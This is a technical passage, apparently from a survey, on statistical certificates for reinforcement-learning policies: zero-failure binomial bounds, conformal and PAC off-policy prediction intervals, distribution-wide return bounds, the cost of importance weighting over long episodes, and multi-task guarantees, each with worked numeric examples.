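where Bin(n, p̄) is the number of failures in n independent episodes that each fail with probability p̄. At any higher failure rate, so few failures would have a probability below δ. With k = 0, this is the zero-failure rule. For δ = 0.05:

| Failures | Bound on p(π) after 2,995 episodes | Episodes needed for a bound of 0.1% |
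|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,294 |

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) recommends this bound for success-or-failure outcomes because it is valid at every sample size. The common alternative assumes that the estimate is normally distributed and can be too optimistic in small samples. For example, if a test has no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the upper bound on the failure probability is also zero.

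The last column of the table applies only if the team fixes the number of episodes in advance. Suppose the team plans 2,995 episodes, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,742 episodes, hoping to see no more. A policy that fails in just over 0.1 percent of episodes then has a 7.6 percent chance of receiving the certificate, rather than 5 percent.

### A policy learned from the same log

The zero-failure rule assumes that the policy was fixed before the test. Suppose 50 treatments each fail in 1.5 percent of cases, and the log has 299 records of each, the number the rule requires for p̄ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. A treatment chosen in advance has a 1.1 percent chance of showing no failures. But a learner picks the treatment with the fewest failures, and the chance that at least one of the 50 shows none is 42 percent. The team would then certify a failure rate of at most 1 percent for a treatment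 that fails in 1.5 percent of cases.

The team can use a union bound, as when choosing the best of several policies, which here raises the requirement from 299 records per treatment to 688. Longer tasks have far more possible policies. A task with 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps has 3⁵⁰, and covering them all at p̄ = 0.001 requires the equivalent of about 57,900 clean episodes for each policy, instead of 2,995.

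The team can instead test the learned policy on a held-out part of the log. The behaviour policy generated those episodes too, so their failure rate estimates how often that policy fails. The team has to select or reweight the episodes before using them to estimate how often the learned policy fails.

### Conformal prediction for a new policy

Most methods that evaluate a policy from another policy's log estimate its average return. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to intervals for individual outcomes. Conformal prediction provides such intervals. Its split form trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict an interval for each case in the rest, the calibration set. It then widens all the intervals by the same amount until they contain, say, 95 percent of the calibration outcomes. If a new case comes from the same distribution,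 its interval misses the outcome with probability at most about 5 percent.

A new policy breaks that last condition because it chooses actions with different probabilities. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) corrects for this in tasks with a context and a single decision per episode. It weights each calibration case by how much more likely its context and reward are under the new policy. The weights require a model of the full distribution of rewards for every context and action, and the intervals can miss too often if that model is wrong. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies weighted conformal prediction to tasks with many steps. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* avoids the reward model by selecting logged cases in which the recorded action matches one drawn from an auxiliary policy, but this works only when the set of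 actions is discrete.

The guarantees of these methods are marginal, so the miss rate can be well above 5 percent for the log at hand.

### A two-level prediction interval

Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, give a guarantee that separates the two risks. They write ε for the permitted miss rate, which we call p̄ because it is a probability per episode. When the behaviour policy is known, their method works as follows:

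1. **Select records.** For each record, compute the ratio of the new policy's probability of the logged action to the behaviour policy's. Let W be the largest possible ratio. Keep the record with probability equal to its ratio divided by W, and otherwise discard it. On average, a fraction 1/W of the log remains, and the kept contexts and rewards have the same distribution as if the new policy had collected them. This is called rejection sampling.
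2. **Train.** Use part of the kept records to estimate a low and a high quantile of the reward for each context. For p̄ = 0.2, these could be the 10th and 90th percentiles.
3. **Score.** For each of the M remaining records, compute how far both ends of the interval would have to move outward to just include the reward. The score is negative if the interval could shrink.
4. **Choose the cut-off.** Find the largest k for which P( Bin(M, p̄) ≤ k ) ≤ δ. Then widen every interval by the smallest amount that leaves at most k of the M rewards outside.

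If even k = 0 does not meet the condition in step 4, the interval covers all possible rewards and is useless. The method therefore needs enough calibration records to satisfy (1 − p̄)^M ≤ δ, the same condition as for a test without failures. For p̄ = δ = 0.05, it needs at least 59 records.

The theorem states that

P_D( P( the reward is outside the interval, given D ) ≤ p̄ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The proof holds the training records fixed, so the candidate intervals are nested and differ only in how much they are widened. If the chosen amount of widening gives a miss rate above p̄, then at most k of M independent records fell outside intervals that each miss with probability above p̄. By the choice of k, this has probability at most δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson calculation in reverse, with the permitted miss rate fixed and the allowed number of misses chosen to fit it.

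For example, suppose there are 1,000 calibration records and the goal is a miss rate of 5 percent. The usual marginal rule leaves 49 rewards outside. Wan and colleagues cite a simple bound by Vovk, under which an interval with a marginal miss rate q has, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, a miss rate of at most

q + √( ln(1/δ) / (2M) )

For q = δ = 0.05 and M = 1,000, this guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 8.9 percent. The exact binomial calculation gives 6.2 percent. If the scores have no ties, the true miss rate exceeds 5 percent for nearly half of all calibration sets. The two-level rule leaves 38 rewards outside instead of 49, and its miss rate is at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

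The simple bound is particularly wasteful for rare events. To certify p̄ = 0.001 at δ = 0.05, it would require about 1.5 million calibration records, compared with 2,995 for the binomial rule.

Wan and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with continuous actions and a permitted miss rate of 20 percent. Each of the 1,000 runs used 2,000 records, half for training and half for calibration, and 10,000 new cases to measure the miss rate. They deliberately gave the method from *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* a wrong model of the rewards, and it generally missed more often than permitted. Rejection sampling mostly met the target with both the marginal rule and the two-level rule. Lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.01 lengthened the two-level intervals only moderately, as expected, because higher confidence requires little extra data.

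In these simulations, the method had to estimate the behaviour policy, which weakens the guarantee by raising the permitted miss rate from p̄ to p̄ plus the average error in the ratios. The user usually doesn't know this error, but Wan and colleagues give an explicit bound on it when the behaviour policy belongs to a known finite list of candidates. With 100 candidates, ratios of at most 2, 10,000 records for the estimate and an extra 5 percent risk of error, the bound adds 15.6 percentage points to the permitted miss rate, which would raise a rate of 5 percent to about 21 percent.

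A prediction interval also differs from a bound on the probability of a named bad outcome. For the new drug in environment 1, an interval that contains only the value 1 has a miss rate of 1 percent, so it is valid for p̄ = 0.05, but every miss is a severe reaction. For p̄ = 0.005, the interval must also include 0, and the patient learns only that either outcome is possible. The miss rate does not apply to each patient separately, and Wan and colleagues note that no useful method can guarantee a miss rate for every context without assumptions about the distribution.

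### Bounds on the whole distribution of returns

If the bad outcome is a return at or below some threshold t, its probability is the value at t of the cumulative distribution function

F(t) = P( return ≤ t )

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) estimates this whole function from logged episodes of any length. At each step of an episode, it divides the evaluated policy's probability of the logged action by the logging policy's, and it multiplies these ratios to get the episode's weight ρ. The estimate of F(t) is the total weight of the episodes with returns at or below t, divided by the number of all logged episodes. Suppose doctors gave a drug at random to 10 percent of 10,000 patients, and 12 of the 1,000 treated patients had a reaction that put the return below t. A policy that always gives the drug has a ratio of 10 for the treated patients and 0 for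 the others, so the estimate is 12 · 10 / 10,000 = 1.2 percent.

To get a guarantee, Chandak and colleagues compute a confidence interval for F at several chosen thresholds and divide δ among them. Since F never decreases, an upper bound at one threshold also applies to all lower thresholds, and a lower bound applies to all higher ones. Together, the intervals give a band that contains the entire function with probability at least 1 − δ. If the upper bounds are 2 percent at a return of 20, 10 percent at 50 and 40 percent at 80, the chance of a return of 35 or less is at most 10 percent.

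The upper edge of the band at t is a value of p̄ for the outcome "return at or below t". Because the band holds at all thresholds simultaneously, the user can choose t after seeing the band. A user who fixes a single threshold in advance can use all of δ for it and get a tighter bound. The band also gives joint bounds on the mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes treatment simulator, a recommender system and a grid world where the policy can't observe the full state. Their bounds on the mean were competitive with those from a specialised method, and their bounds on the variance often needed about a tenth of the data that an earlier method required. Bounds on tail-dependent measures such as CVaR took more data to tighten than bounds on the median.

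They also offer much tighter intervals based on the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the log to see how the estimate varies. These intervals are only approximate and can be badly wrong for rare disasters. If the log contains no failures, neither does any resample, so the estimate doesn't vary at all.

The guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change. If a new hospital's distribution function can differ from the old one by up to 0.01 at any point, Chandak and colleagues widen the band by 0.01 in both directions. This is a minor correction to a bound of 10 percent, but it makes a bound of 0.1 percent impossible. In simulations of a recommender system whose users' interests drifted over 1,000 episodes, the bounds that ignored the drift failed to contain the future distribution.

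Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, give an explicit formula for tasks with a single decision. If no ratio exceeds W, then with probability at least 1 − δ their estimate of F is wrong at every threshold by at most

W · √( 8 · ln(4/δ) / n )

This margin is the same for common and rare outcomes, so certifying a failure rate of 0.1 percent requires a margin of at most 0.001. At δ = 0.05, that takes about 35 million records, even when the two policies are identical and W = 1. The zero-failure rule requires 2,995 clean episodes. The formula suits moderate risks better. With W = 5, about 350,000 records reduce the margin to 5 percentage points. Bourigault and Bourigault's certificate for budget overruns scales better for rare outcomes.

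Huang and colleagues also combine the weights with a model of the rewards, using the weighted data to correct the model's errors. On one of two test datasets, where the model was fairly accurate, the combined estimate needed about a tenth as much data as weighting alone to reach the same error. On the other, it was worse until the log was large enough to train a good model. The proven margin for the combined estimate is wider than the one above, so a user who needs a guarantee doesn't yet benefit.

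### The price of off-policy data

The method of Wan and colleagues covers only single decisions, and they leave longer episodes to future work. One could apply the same rejection step to whole episodes by multiplying the ratios over all steps, but the largest possible ratio is then a product too. If it is 1.5 at each of 20 steps, the product is

1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325

and only one logged episode in 3,325 survives on average. To end up with 2,995 usable episodes, the log has to contain about 10 million.

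The reason is clearest when the new policy always picks the same action in a given state. A ratio of 1.5 then means that the doctors in the log chose that action two thirds of the time, so the chance that they followed the new policy at all 20 steps is (2/3)²⁰, or one in 3,325. Reweighting episodes instead of discarding them makes no difference here, because each episode has a weight of either 3,325 or 0.

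The number of logged episodes needed for 2,995 usable ones depends strongly on both the ratio and the length of the episode:

| Largest ratio per step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4,800 | 20,100 |
| 1.5 | 22,700 | 10 million |
| 2 | 95,800 | 3.1 billion |

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the variance of their estimates grows exponentially with episode length, and that this may be unavoidable when the observations don't capture the full state of the environment. Their method also requires a log of the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which hospital records don't contain.

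*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) handles tasks that continue indefinitely by combining a learned model of the return with weights over a limited number of steps. Using more steps makes the weights harder to estimate, especially when the policy being evaluated differs a lot from the one that collected the data. When the data come from another policy, the method's coverage guarantee is asymptotic. It holds in the limit as the log grows, so it doesn't certify an interval computed from a log of fixed size.

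A policy that changes few decisions can be evaluated with far fewer logged episodes. Sharma and colleagues' method, for instance, leaves most decisions to the doctor, and the ratio at those steps is 1. If the new policy departs from current practice at only one of the 20 steps in each episode, and the ratio at that step is at most 1.5, about 4,500 logged episodes are enough. For policies that change more, a supervised trial may be the only realistic test, since 2,995 new episodes are easier to obtain than 10 million logged ones, but the trial exposes people to the failures it is meant to detect.

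### A new task as a further random draw

So far, the test episodes and the deployed episodes have come from the same environment. Schnitzer and colleagues consider a policy that has to work in many environments, such as one for a warehouse robot that encounters different objects and floors in each building. They call each environment a task, assume that tasks are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and want a guarantee for the next, unseen task.

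The user sets a required level b for the policy's average performance within a task. If performance is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one, this average is the success rate, and b = 0.99 means that at most 1 percent of episodes in that task may fail. The guarantee has the form

P( the share of tasks with performance below b is at most s ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability covers the sampled tasks and the test episodes in them. For success and failure, the guarantee therefore contains three separate numbers: δ for the test data, s for the tasks, and 1 − b for the episodes within a task. Schnitzer and colleagues write ε for s.

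Their method has two stages. It runs the policy m times in each of n sampled tasks and computes a lower bound on performance in each task, which may be wrong with probability β. It then counts the tasks whose lower bound is below b. Call that number k. The certified share s solves

P( Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K ) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P( Bin(n, s) ≤ n − K )

K is the number of lower bounds that have to be correct, out of the n − k that reached b. Requiring all of them to be correct is too strict when n is large, because a few will probably be wrong. The term δ/(n + 1) comes from a union bound over the possible values of K, so the user can try them all and keep the smallest s.

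The paper's experiments use β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, with between 50 and 200 tasks. If every single test episode succeeds, the formulas give these certificates:

| Tasks × episodes per task | Total episodes | Share of tasks that may fall short, s | Certified failure rate in the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 100 | 5,000 | 20.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 × 300 | 30,000 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| 200 × 1,000 | 200,000 | 7.1% | 0.9% |

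After 200,000 episodes without a failure, the policy could still perform badly in 7.1 percent of tasks. If the success rate in each of the 200 tasks were known exactly, the zero-failure rule would reduce this figure to 2.3 percent.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with two slippery bridges, on two simulated running robots whose mass and size varied, and in a navigation task with changing instructions. They repeated the sampling ten times for each setting and compared the certificates with estimates from 10 million episodes per environment. The certificates held in all cases and were closest to these estimates where the policy was most reliable. For the running robots, performance meant the average return in each task, so those certificates don't bound how often an episode goes badly.

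They distinguish this guarantee from one for the next episode, where a new task is drawn and the policy runs in it once:

P( the episode's result is at least t ) ≥ 1 − p̄

Their formula has δ in place of p̄, although δ is the confidence parameter elsewhere in the paper. They recommend the task-level guarantee when a policy will run many times in the same place. For example, a robot may slip occasionally as long as its long-run output is good enough. The next-episode guarantee is for settings where a single failure is unacceptable, and their example is medical decision-making.

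If the next episode comes from a new task, 1,000 runs in one task are not 1,000 independent tests, because they all share the same task. Suppose the policy always fails in 1 percent of tasks and never fails in the others, and we run it 1,000 times in each of 200 sampled tasks. The chance that the sample includes none of the tasks where it fails is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent, and in that case all 200,000 episodes succeed. Someone who treated these episodes as independent would claim, with 99 percent confidence, a failure probability of at most 0.0023 percent. The true probability for an episode in a new task is 1 percent, more than 400 times higher.

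With one run in each of the 200 tasks, the tests are independent, so 200 successes bound the probability of failure in the next episode at 2.3 percent with 99 percent confidence. The task-level certificate from 200,000 clean episodes gives a looser bound of about 8 percent, since the policy might always fail in the 7.1 percent of tasks that the certificate doesn't cover. The additional runs measure reliability within each sampled task, but they don't reveal tasks that the sample missed.

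A next-episode guarantee can use several runs per task, although Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that it can use only one. The success rates observed in different tasks are independent, and their average estimates the next episode's chance of success, so a bound such as Hoeffding's applies to them directly. Extra runs make each rate less noisy, but the number of independent observations remains the number of tasks.
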